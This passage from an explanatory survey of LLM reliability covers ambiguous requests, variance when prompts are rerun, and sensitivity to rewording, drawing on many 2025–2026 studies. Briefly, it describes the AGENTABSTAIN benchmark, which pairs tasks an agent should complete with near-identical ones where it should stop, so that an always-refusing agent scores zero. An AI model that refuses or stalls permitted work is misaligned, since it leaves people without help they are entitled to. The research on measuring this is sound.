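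| Clarified | "How much did we spend on travel in the calendar year 2025?" | Gives £41,200 | If the figure is wrong, the model has trouble with the spreadsheet |

The results from Su and Cardie show why the clarified version matters. GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of the clear questions correctly but only 53.2% of the ambiguous ones, so ambiguity seems to have cost it about 15 points. But it answered only 55.0% of the clarified versions correctly. Much of the gap probably arose because the ambiguous questions were about harder subjects. (The scores are not strictly comparable, since a question with many readings has many clarified versions.)

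Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, applied the same principle to AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel. Each of their 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should complete and a near-identical one where it should stop or ask, and the agent has to get both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

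Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right. Some of the pairs cover reasons to stop other than ambiguity, such as broken tools. On ambiguous actions alone, GLM-5 did best, with 53.3%.

The scoring rules also need to allow for all four responses. Yadav and colleagues would accept a reply that gives both travel figures with clear labels. Su and Cardie's judge would record it as an ordinary answer. Dutta and colleagues leave such replies out of their test and say that each figure could count as a separate assumption. Two tests could therefore rank the same models differently because only one credits this kind of reply.

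### What a simulated user cannot show

The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* is designed to notice every wrong assumption, and it never leaves in frustration. Dutta and colleagues say they did not intend it to replicate real users and that their measures may not fully capture how dissatisfied a real person would be. A repeated question counts the same regardless of how much time the user has.

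Real people often miss mistakes. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of 21 participants identified a recommendation that broke one of the stated requirements. In the main experiment, 180 people made everyday choices, such as which smart lock to buy. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone then reviewed three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement.

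Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, someone who had asked for professional installation might accept a plan that included it but missed the one-week deadline. In terms of the earlier rule, asking a question makes one wrong guess less likely but can make other mistakes more harmful, because the user is less likely to catch them.

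Users may be less tolerant of questions than the higher satisfaction suggests, because the study's conditions were favourable. Zheng and colleagues selected the questions for relevance and asked only two per decision. They also tailored the recommendations to the answers, which may explain some of the satisfaction. The participants were paid to work through invented scenarios, so they had little reason to leave when a question irritated them. To measure annoyance, researchers would need to observe people doing their own work with models that ask different numbers of questions, and record when the users ignore a question or give up.

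## Variance when the same prompt is run again

Given the same request, a model may ask which year the user means on one run and silently guess on the next. Users call such a model "unstable", or remark that "sometimes it works". Itzhak and colleagues put these remarks under reliability, which they define as consistency across reruns and robustness to small changes in the prompt. Consistency and robustness need separate tests, because a model could answer one wording identically every time and still fail when the user adds a comma. This section covers rerun variance, which is how much replies, or their success, differ when exactly the same prompt is run again.

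### Why identical prompts give different replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If one token has a probability of 70% and another has 30%, about three replies in ten will continue with the less likely token. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can change the rest of the reply.

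A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the same prompt often produces different replies even though the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to the way servers add up numbers.

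Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher.

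Even with random sampling turned off, the same prompt can get different replies, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a reply can change because more people are using the service, even though nothing from their conversations leaks into it. A common explanation is that the processor's many cores finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines showed that this can't be the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave identical results.

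Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the server's time from 26 to 42 seconds.

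Temperature 0 can also make a model worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models on 500 real software problems, running each configuration ten times. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, using the same tools. Its score varied between runs by about as much at both temperatures.

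The third cause is a change to the model or the product. A company can update the model behind a chatbot, edit its hidden instructions or replace its search tool without changing the chatbot's name. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations also receives different input each time, even if the visible prompt is identical. A tester can check for changes to the product by running the prompt several times in fresh conversations on one day and again a week later. If the replies agree within each day but differ between the two days, something in the product has probably changed.

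### Differences in wording, meaning and success

Many differences between runs are harmless. If Feynman's birthplace is given as Queens in one run and New York City in another, both answers are true because Queens is part of the city.

Differences in meaning matter more than differences in wording. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 real users' prompts on five models, ten times each. One prompt asked whether HTTPS, the standard for encrypted web connections, makes a site safe. Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored 9 or above for quality, so grading them one at a time did not reveal the contradiction.

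Such contradictions seem to be fairly rare on these prompts. The share of prompts answered consistently ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4. But the standard was lenient. The study compared the ten replies to each prompt in pairs, checking whether one followed from the other, and counted the prompt as consistent if the score exceeded 0.5. If that score is the share of pairs that agree, a prompt would pass even if seven replies gave one answer and three gave another, because 24 of the 45 pairs would agree.

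Differences in success are easiest to establish when a program can check the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. This difference in wording may have caused the runs to diverge, though a single pair of runs isn't enough to prove it.

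Replies to the same prompt can differ in method or wording without differing in correctness, and the reverse is also true. Two runs may solve a problem by different methods and both succeed, while two almost identical replies may differ in a digit that makes one of them wrong.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance that one run succeeds. If the runs are independent, then over k runs:

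chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all succeed = p^k

Researchers usually write the chance of at least one success in k runs as pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed as pass^k. If each run has a 0.9 chance of success, then for five runs pass@k is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999 and pass^k is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Someone who uses this model once every working day will get through a week without a failure about 59% of the time.

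The first figure suits a programmer who has automatic tests and can keep whichever of five attempts passes. It has little practical value if the user can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. The second figure suits a company that lets a model process refunds, because handling one customer's refund correctly doesn't make up for getting another's wrong.

Two models can have the same average score but differ in how much their results on each task vary between runs. Suppose Models A and B each solve an average of 80 out of 100 tasks per run. Model A always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20, while Model B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run.

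| Over five runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per run | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks solved every time | 80% | About 33% |

Two models can have the same average success rate even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks from run to run. A user of the first model can learn which tasks to avoid. A user of the second can't predict the next failure, but can usually get a correct answer by trying again.

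Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found a real pair of this kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to software, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the company's records ended up exactly as they should.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per run | 58.3% | 57.4% |
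| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost equal averages, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved in every run, and Kimi-K3 had far fewer that it never solved. Some of this variation comes from the test rather than the models. A language model played the user, and its wording differed between runs after a fixed opening request, so the results partly reflect sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also counted technical faults as failures.

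Most models probably fall between two extremes, having the same chance of success on every problem and always solving the same problems. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the software problems on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. If it always solved the same problems, both would be 34.4%. It evidently solves some problems reliably, others occasionally and many hardly ever.

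There are two ways to estimate the chance of repeated success from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in eight of ten runs, the obvious estimate for five successes in a row is 0.8^5, or 33%. The alternative is to find the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only successes, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. The second method is correct on average over many tasks, while the first tends to be too high.

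Bjarnason and colleagues used the second method. Li and colleagues used the first, because the second gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. The first method makes Kimi-K3 look somewhat more dependable. Li and colleagues report a 17.6% chance of 20 successes in a row, but the model achieved this on only 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%).

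*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when every run succeeds, the estimated margin of error falls to zero, but the true success rate may still be below 100%. After five successes in five runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48%, and after 20 in 20, as low as 83%.

### Three recent measurements

Studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how much replies vary. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, October 2026) reported the greatest instability. Eight models summarised 100 customer-support records by answering three questions, about the main reasons for the feedback, the main problems and the most wanted features. Each model answered each question ten times.

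Their main measure, theme churn, compares the lists of themes in two answers:

theme churn = 1 − 2 × (themes in common) ÷ (total themes in both lists)

If two answers list five themes each and share two, four of the ten entries match, so churn is 1 − 4 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even with the steadiest model, a manager who asked twice for the top five reasons could expect only about two to appear in both lists. These figures cover only answers in the required format, which Qwen 3.7 Plus produced in 14 of 30 attempts.

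Themes varied much less between runs when a system had sorted the records into saved categories before anyone asked a question. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, this reduced churn from 0.77 to 0.10, and the counts for themes that appeared in both answers always matched. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the categories could make the themes unstable again.

In *When Elo Lies* (February 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues entered five models in eight past contests from Codeforces, a programming contest site, three times each. They then calculated the Codeforces rating that matched each model's rank among the human contestants. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in its first run, 1,503 in its second and 1,483 in its third, a range of 349 points. On this scale, a player rated 349 points above another should win about 88% of the time. Kimi K2's average varied by only 29 points.

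Scores hardly changed between runs in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, July 2026). Three models each answered 993 practice questions about Scrum, a method of organising software teams, five times under each of three sets of instructions. A model's best and worst runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, or about 2 to 16 questions.

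The kind of score explains much of the contrast. One Scrum question changes the total by a tenth of a point, and questions gained and lost between runs may cancel out. In a hard contest, solving one problem can change the rating far more. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a top-division contest in one run and none in another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points. Averaged over eight contests, that difference shifts its overall rating by about 169 points.

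A model's total score can therefore stay steady while its answers vary. If Model B from the earlier example attempted 1,000 tasks, its score would usually stay within about 2.5 points of 80%, even though it would have a one-in-five chance of failing each task. Theme churn compares the contents of two answers directly, so differences between them do not cancel out as they do in a total score.

Gemini 3 Flash's total scores on the Scrum questions varied less between runs than chance alone would predict. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of about 0.54 points between runs. Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.10 with the plainest instructions. It probably got mostly the same questions right each time, although Vilar and colleagues report stability for total scores rather than for individual questions.

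The form of the question also affects how much the answers vary. A true-or-false question has two possible answers, whereas 100 customer records can be grouped in many sensible ways. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single task. A DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, its answers averaged 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. Some of that gap may come from wording, since a justification can be phrased in more ways than a reference.

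The three studies also used different models, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from the task. A fair comparison would use the same models in all three.

### Deciding whether two replies are the same

An exact comparison of texts would have counted 80 different answers about Feynman, though most of them may have meant much the same thing. A tester who cares about meaning needs a looser rule for treating two answers as the same, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result.

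Bagal and colleagues used a program to score how similar two theme names are in meaning, and counted the names as the same theme if they scored 0.82 or above. They then repeated the analysis with other thresholds, using one set of answers from Claude Fable 5.

| Similarity needed to count as the same theme | Theme churn |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 |

The same answers look fairly stable under the loosest rule for matching themes and very unstable under the strictest. No threshold is obviously correct, since "late deliveries" and "delivery problems" might be one theme to a manager and two to the person who runs the warehouse. But the system with saved categories was more stable at every threshold tested. A comparison between two systems under the same rule is therefore easier to defend than a claim that a model changes 55% of its themes.

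Two replies to the same prompt can contradict each other and still get a high similarity score. For example, "HTTPS guarantees the site's domain" and "HTTPS does not guarantee the site's domain" share nearly all their words. Checking whether one reply follows from the other is a better way to find contradictions. An LLM judge can do this, but its verdict may also change when it is run again.

### How many runs are enough, and what they cost

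The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. Suppose a model's total score has a standard deviation of s points between runs, and the tester wants to detect a difference of d points between two models. A common approximation for the number of runs of each model is

runs ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Bjarnason and colleagues observed a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs. Halving the difference to one point quadruples the number of runs to 36. Both run counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

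A test of a single prompt is much less precise. The rule from the first section passes a model if at least nine of ten replies meet the requirements. A model whose replies meet them 90% of the time would pass 74% of the time, while one whose replies meet them only 70% of the time would still pass 15% of the time. Trying a prompt just twice provides far less evidence.

Extra runs also can't replace a wide range of tasks. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra more than 10,000 times, but its average of 58.3% still has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, because another set of 507 business tasks might have been easier or harder. Running the same tasks more often would barely reduce that margin.

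The cost of running a prompt again depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. Bagal and colleagues paid about $0.29 per answer when Claude Fable 5 read 100 records, $1.71 for 1,000 records and $9.55 for 5,000. Ten runs of each of three questions would cost about $9 with 100 records and $287 with 5,000. They requested only five runs per question at the largest size. For someone testing a chatbot by hand, the main extra work is reading ten replies instead of one.

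### Stable answers can be wrong

Rerunning a prompt can reveal errors that a model makes only on some runs, but not those it makes every time. Suppose a user runs each task five times and takes the most common answer. If each task has one correct answer, Model B would be right at least 94% of the time, up from 80%. Model A would stay at 80%, because it gets the same 20 tasks wrong on every run.

One question in the Scrum study asked whether the Product Owner, who decides what the team should build, is "the main person responsible for engaging the stakeholders". The answer key marks this as false because, under the official guide, that job belongs to the whole team. All three models answered that it was true. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the popular view of the role from years of online discussion. Running the question again would probably have produced the same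 wrong answer and made it look more certain.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the test may also be at fault. Another question was about where a team records its most important improvements after reviewing its work. All three models chose the task list for the next work period, but the answer key gives the long-term list. The official guide allows such improvements to go straight into the next period's list, so the models' answer was defensible, and Vilar and colleagues treat the question as ambiguous.

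### When variety is wanted

Whether variance is desirable depends on the task. A novelist who asks for a plot five times probably wants five different plots, so a model that returns the same one each time has failed, however good the plot is. In a monthly report to managers, though, themes that change from run to run would be a fault.

Even then, the user may want some things to stay the same. If the novelist asks for a plot under 150 words in which the detective survives, every reply should meet both conditions. A tester can run the prompt ten times and count separately how many replies meet both conditions and how many distinct plots there are. If all ten plots are different but the detective dies in four, the model would score well on variety and badly on consistency. A single measure of how much the replies differ would mix the two.

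## Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt

Itzhak and colleagues define the other half of reliability as robustness to small changes in the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much replies, or their success, change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. To measure it, a tester has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing and allow for the differences that rerunning the same prompt would produce anyway.

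### When a change keeps the meaning

Suppose a developer types, "Write a Python function that checks whether two whole numbers differ in exactly one bit." The table shows five small changes to this request.

| Change | New request | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Wriet a Python funtion that checks..." | Yes |
| Layout | The same words, with a line break in the middle | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "I need a Python function that tells me if exactly one bit differs between two integers." | Yes |
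| Added word | "Write a simple Python function that checks..." | No |
| Missing word | "...whether two whole numbers differ in one bit" | Doubtful, since "one" could now mean "at least one" |

The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the meaning changes. The paraphrase replaces most of the sentence and keeps its meaning, but removing the word "exactly" may change it.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a change to a prompt meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered in the riskiest ways, and it found only five that broke this rule. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

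This definition works well for questions with one correct answer, but less well for open-ended requests. It treats "write a function" and "write a simple function" as equivalent because the same automatic tests would accept the same code for both, even though a user who adds "simple" is asking for something different. A one-line solution based on XOR satisfies the first request, but a beginner may need a loop that compares the digits one by one. For these requests, a better rule is that a change preserves meaning if the same replies would satisfy both wordings.

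A model that returns the XOR one-liner both times is consistent, but it has ignored the word "simple". A tester who counted every changed reply as instability would prefer it to a model that followed the instruction. (Itzhak and colleagues change requests deliberately when they adapt prompts to particular users, as a later section describes.)

### Separating wording from chance

Suppose three phrasings of a request succeed 100%, 80% and 60% of the time. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This variance has two parts:

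- Between phrasings, the variance is the average squared distance of the three success rates from 0.8, which is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.027.
- Within phrasings, the variance comes from reruns. For a phrasing with success rate p it is p × (1 − p), so the average is (0 + 0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 3, or about 0.133.

Phrasing therefore accounts for only a sixth of the variance, even though the best phrasing succeeds 40 points more often than the worst.

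A user who changes a comma and gets a different answer will often wrongly blame the comma. If the prompt succeeds 80% of the time with or without the comma, one attempt with it and one without will have different outcomes 32% of the time. People also tend to edit a prompt after it fails. The next attempt would succeed 80% of the time anyway, so an edit that has no effect will seem to fix four failures out of five.

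Running the old wording again is a sensible check, but a few reruns rarely show whether the change in wording made a difference. By the approximation in the previous section, telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 runs of each wording. With only one run per wording, a tester can't separate the variance between wordings from the variance between runs of the same wording.

### The dispute over whether sensitivity is real

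Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which rejects correct answers given in an unexpected form. Romanou and colleagues, who tested different things, report large drops in accuracy and changes in model rankings, with leading models of the time also affected.

| | Hua and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
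| Models | Four small open models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Six open models of various sizes, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Benchmarks | Three multiple-choice and three open-ended | Six multiple-choice, plus coding and maths for two models |
| Changes | 12 versions of the instructions and layout around each question | Typos, split or missing words, extra characters, added text and paraphrases |
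| Scoring | Rigid rules, then an LLM judge that sees the correct answer | A program reads the letter that the model puts inside an answer tag |
| Runs per wording | One | One |

For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues varied the prompt template, such as whether the options had letters or numbers and whether the model should reply in a set sentence. Their rigid scoring method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options and ignored its written reply. With this method, the small model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge instead compared the written replies with the correct answers, the standard deviation was only about half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates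 rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On a maths benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's. But on a reading benchmark, a rigid scoring rule gave "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer was "50 years".

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions. The mark was the same with all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability, though the template did change the mark on the other 27%, with gains on some questions presumably cancelling losses on others.

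Romanou and colleagues grouped their changes by type. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Extra characters at both ends | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
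| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline drop of "up to ~21%" comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks reduced accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance for questions with four or five options. Many replies therefore probably contained no answer that the program could read, which is the problem Hua and colleagues describe. Someone reading the reply in a chat window might not mind a missing tag, but software that relies on the tag would fail.

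Scoring does not explain all of the lost accuracy. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2% when the prompts contained typos, missing words or extra spaces. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

These losses followed severe damage to the text. The default setting puts typos in about half the words, and few users type that badly. The damage also had an unusual effect on code, because models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. Damaged words reduced Qwen3 32B's score on a coding benchmark from 37% to 1%.

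A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between neighbouring models counts as a different order, though it leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Paraphrases typically changed the order only a little more than such a swap, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Quotation marks and blank lines were more disruptive, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

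Romanou and colleagues also split the variance, but into a part between questions and a part between wordings of the same question. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude. They call these figures upper bounds because they ran each wording only once, so the figures include any variance that would appear between reruns of the same wording.

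The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that paraphrasing hardly changes average accuracy for most models. GPT-5 is the main exception, but its loss of 5.7 points has a wide margin of error (0.7 to 12.4) and may depend on the minimal reasoning setting. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or stray quotation marks, so their results can't show that those are harmless. Romanou and colleagues did not use an LLM judge to mark the answers, which makes it impossible to tell from their results how much of the drop in scores came from the format of the replies rather than the answers themselves. Marking the same replies with and without an LLM judge would resolve much of the dispute.

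Using an LLM judge can also add new sensitivity because the judge has its own prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this by giving two small OpenAI models two equivalent sets of judging instructions, with 20 trials per question. One judge preferred the same reply under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other did so on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. On that easier task, the judge used by Hua and colleagues agreed closely with the students (kappa 0.92).

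### One character between examples

Layout can matter much more than paraphrasing when a prompt contains worked examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the examples, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

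Su and colleagues could make any model in their ranking come first by choosing which character separated the examples in the prompt. This choice therefore matters when comparing models on a benchmark, but it probably matters less in ordinary chats, where few people type a series of examples with a symbol between them. A simple remedy is to tell the model which character separates the examples, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 14 points.

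### How reliably a model answers across paraphrases

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of paraphrasing on each question separately. It defines a question's accessibility as the share of wordings with the same meaning that the model answers correctly, and a model's accessibility profile as the distribution of these shares across a benchmark.

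GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "casual" or "reorder the clauses". Faghih and colleagues discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if LLM judges found the meaning the same and a separate program found that each wording implied the other. People who checked 1,072 pairs agreed with this procedure about 97% of the time. Each question had at least five wordings, typically seven to ten.

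Faghih and colleagues call a question reliable if a model succeeds on every wording of it, absent if it succeeds on none, and brittle if it succeeds on only some. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 37% on MMLU and about 20% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models were mostly small or old, so current leading models may do better.

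As with reruns, models with similar average scores can suit different users. On a test of software tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average success across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on every one of five wordings (Reliable@5), but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one (Access@5). These measures resemble pass^k and pass@k from the previous section, except that each attempt uses a different wording.

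Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders for 53% of 118 pairs with similar averages, but many of those gaps were tiny. Only 11 pairs differed by more than two points on both measures.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, Faghih and colleagues ran each of seven wordings of every question five times on four models, with random sampling switched on. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two replies differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. By the variance split above, wording accounts for roughly 60% of the variation within a question, compared with a sixth in the invented example.

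The main results used one run per wording, with random sampling switched off. When Faghih and colleagues reran the maths problems the same way, only 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Because each accessibility estimate combines several outcomes, these changes altered the estimates for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. A single chance failure also causes a reliable question to be classed as brittle, so the reported share of brittle questions is probably somewhat too high. They did not rerun the other benchmarks, so the size of this error there is unknown.

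### What makes wording matter more

A phrasing that helps with one question often hurts with another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models and found that these interactions between phrasing and question explained 54% of the variation in results for individual questions. Usually, no single phrasing was best or worst throughout. This helps explain why averages can be stable while many individual answers change, and why a prompt-writing tip that worked once may not work again.

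Results are also more sensitive to wording when the prompt is vague. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared full instructions with minimal prompts that did not properly explain the task or list the possible answers. Results varied more with the minimal prompts. Each wording of an incomplete request may lead the model to a different interpretation, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how the model handles ambiguity.

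*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variants, those that performed well also gave more consistent results. They tended to use precise technical terms and say explicitly what to do. The consistency may be partly arithmetic, since the results of a prompt that nearly always succeeds can't vary much.

Evidence on model size is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models and found larger ones less sensitive, while Su and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was as sensitive to separators as an 8-billion-parameter one. The two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues measured how combinations of words contributed to an answer inside the model. These contributions often changed even when the answer stayed the same, and a user would not notice such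 a change.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a possible explanation for this sensitivity. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In the models tested, which had at most four billion parameters, the internal representations of two equivalent prompts moved further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the representations to match at one layer made the model less sensitive to differences between the prompts.

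### Finding wordings that people would type

Paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to answer than real prompts. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the model may standardise the language or write in a way that other models handle well. Prompts with heavy artificial typos may be harder to answer than real ones. A test that uses only these two kinds of change could miss the short, slightly clumsy requests that many people type.

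Conversation logs show how users actually word their requests, but users often rephrase a request because the first reply was poor, and they may add missing information when they do. A tester who treats the two versions as equivalent will then attribute the effect of that information to the wording. Comparing first messages from different users who wanted the same thing is safer, although someone has to work out what each user wanted.

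The tester can also ask 20 people to write the request themselves. The tester should show them the goal rather than a sample prompt, which they might copy. For the bit function, the tester could show a few pairs of numbers with the correct result for each. The tester can then separate the requests that are equivalent, which test sensitivity to wording, from the vague ones, which test how the model handles ambiguity. Discarding the vague ones would make the model look more dependable than it would be for those 20 people.

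### Reporting the average, the worst case or the spread

For the three phrasings that succeed 100%, 80% and 60% of the time, the average is 80%, the worst case is 60% and the spread is 40 points. The average predicts how often users will succeed only if it weights each phrasing by how often users type it. If 90% of users type the best phrasing, 8% the middle one and 2% the worst, the average success rate is 97.6%. Faghih and colleagues weight all phrasings equally and suggest using observed frequencies in future work.

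The worst case matters more when a failure is costly and users can't be expected to find a better phrasing. But chance easily distorts it. If 12 phrasings all have a true success rate of 80% and a tester runs each ten times, there is a 79% chance that at least one will score 60% or lower. A tester who finds a poor phrasing should therefore run it again before reporting it as the worst case. Adding phrasings can lower the worst score but can't raise it, so two models should be compared on the same set.

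The gap between the best and worst scores depends heavily on extremes. GPT-4o's scores with the 30 separators had a range of 46 points but a standard deviation of only 8.8, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Readers would learn much more from a report that gave the standard deviation and named the worst character as well as giving the range.

The average score, the worst score and the spread across phrasings can all miss changes in individual answers. If a model answers half the questions correctly under phrasing A and only the other half under phrasing B, the average and worst scores are both 50% and the spread is zero, even though it answers no question correctly under both phrasings. The share of questions answered correctly under every phrasing would reveal this.

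Testing several wordings need not take more replies than an ordinary benchmark run. Faghih and colleagues simulated tests that asked only half of the questions, each in two wordings, which takes as many replies as asking all of them in one wording. On five of the six benchmarks, these tests estimated average success across wordings about as precisely as an ordinary test with the same number of questions estimated accuracy. The share of questions on which the model succeeded with both wordings was harder to estimate on the smaller benchmarks.

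## Reliability as users perceive it

Perceived reliability is how dependable users think a model is. It can differ from the success rate a tester would measure, partly because most users see too few replies to estimate that rate.

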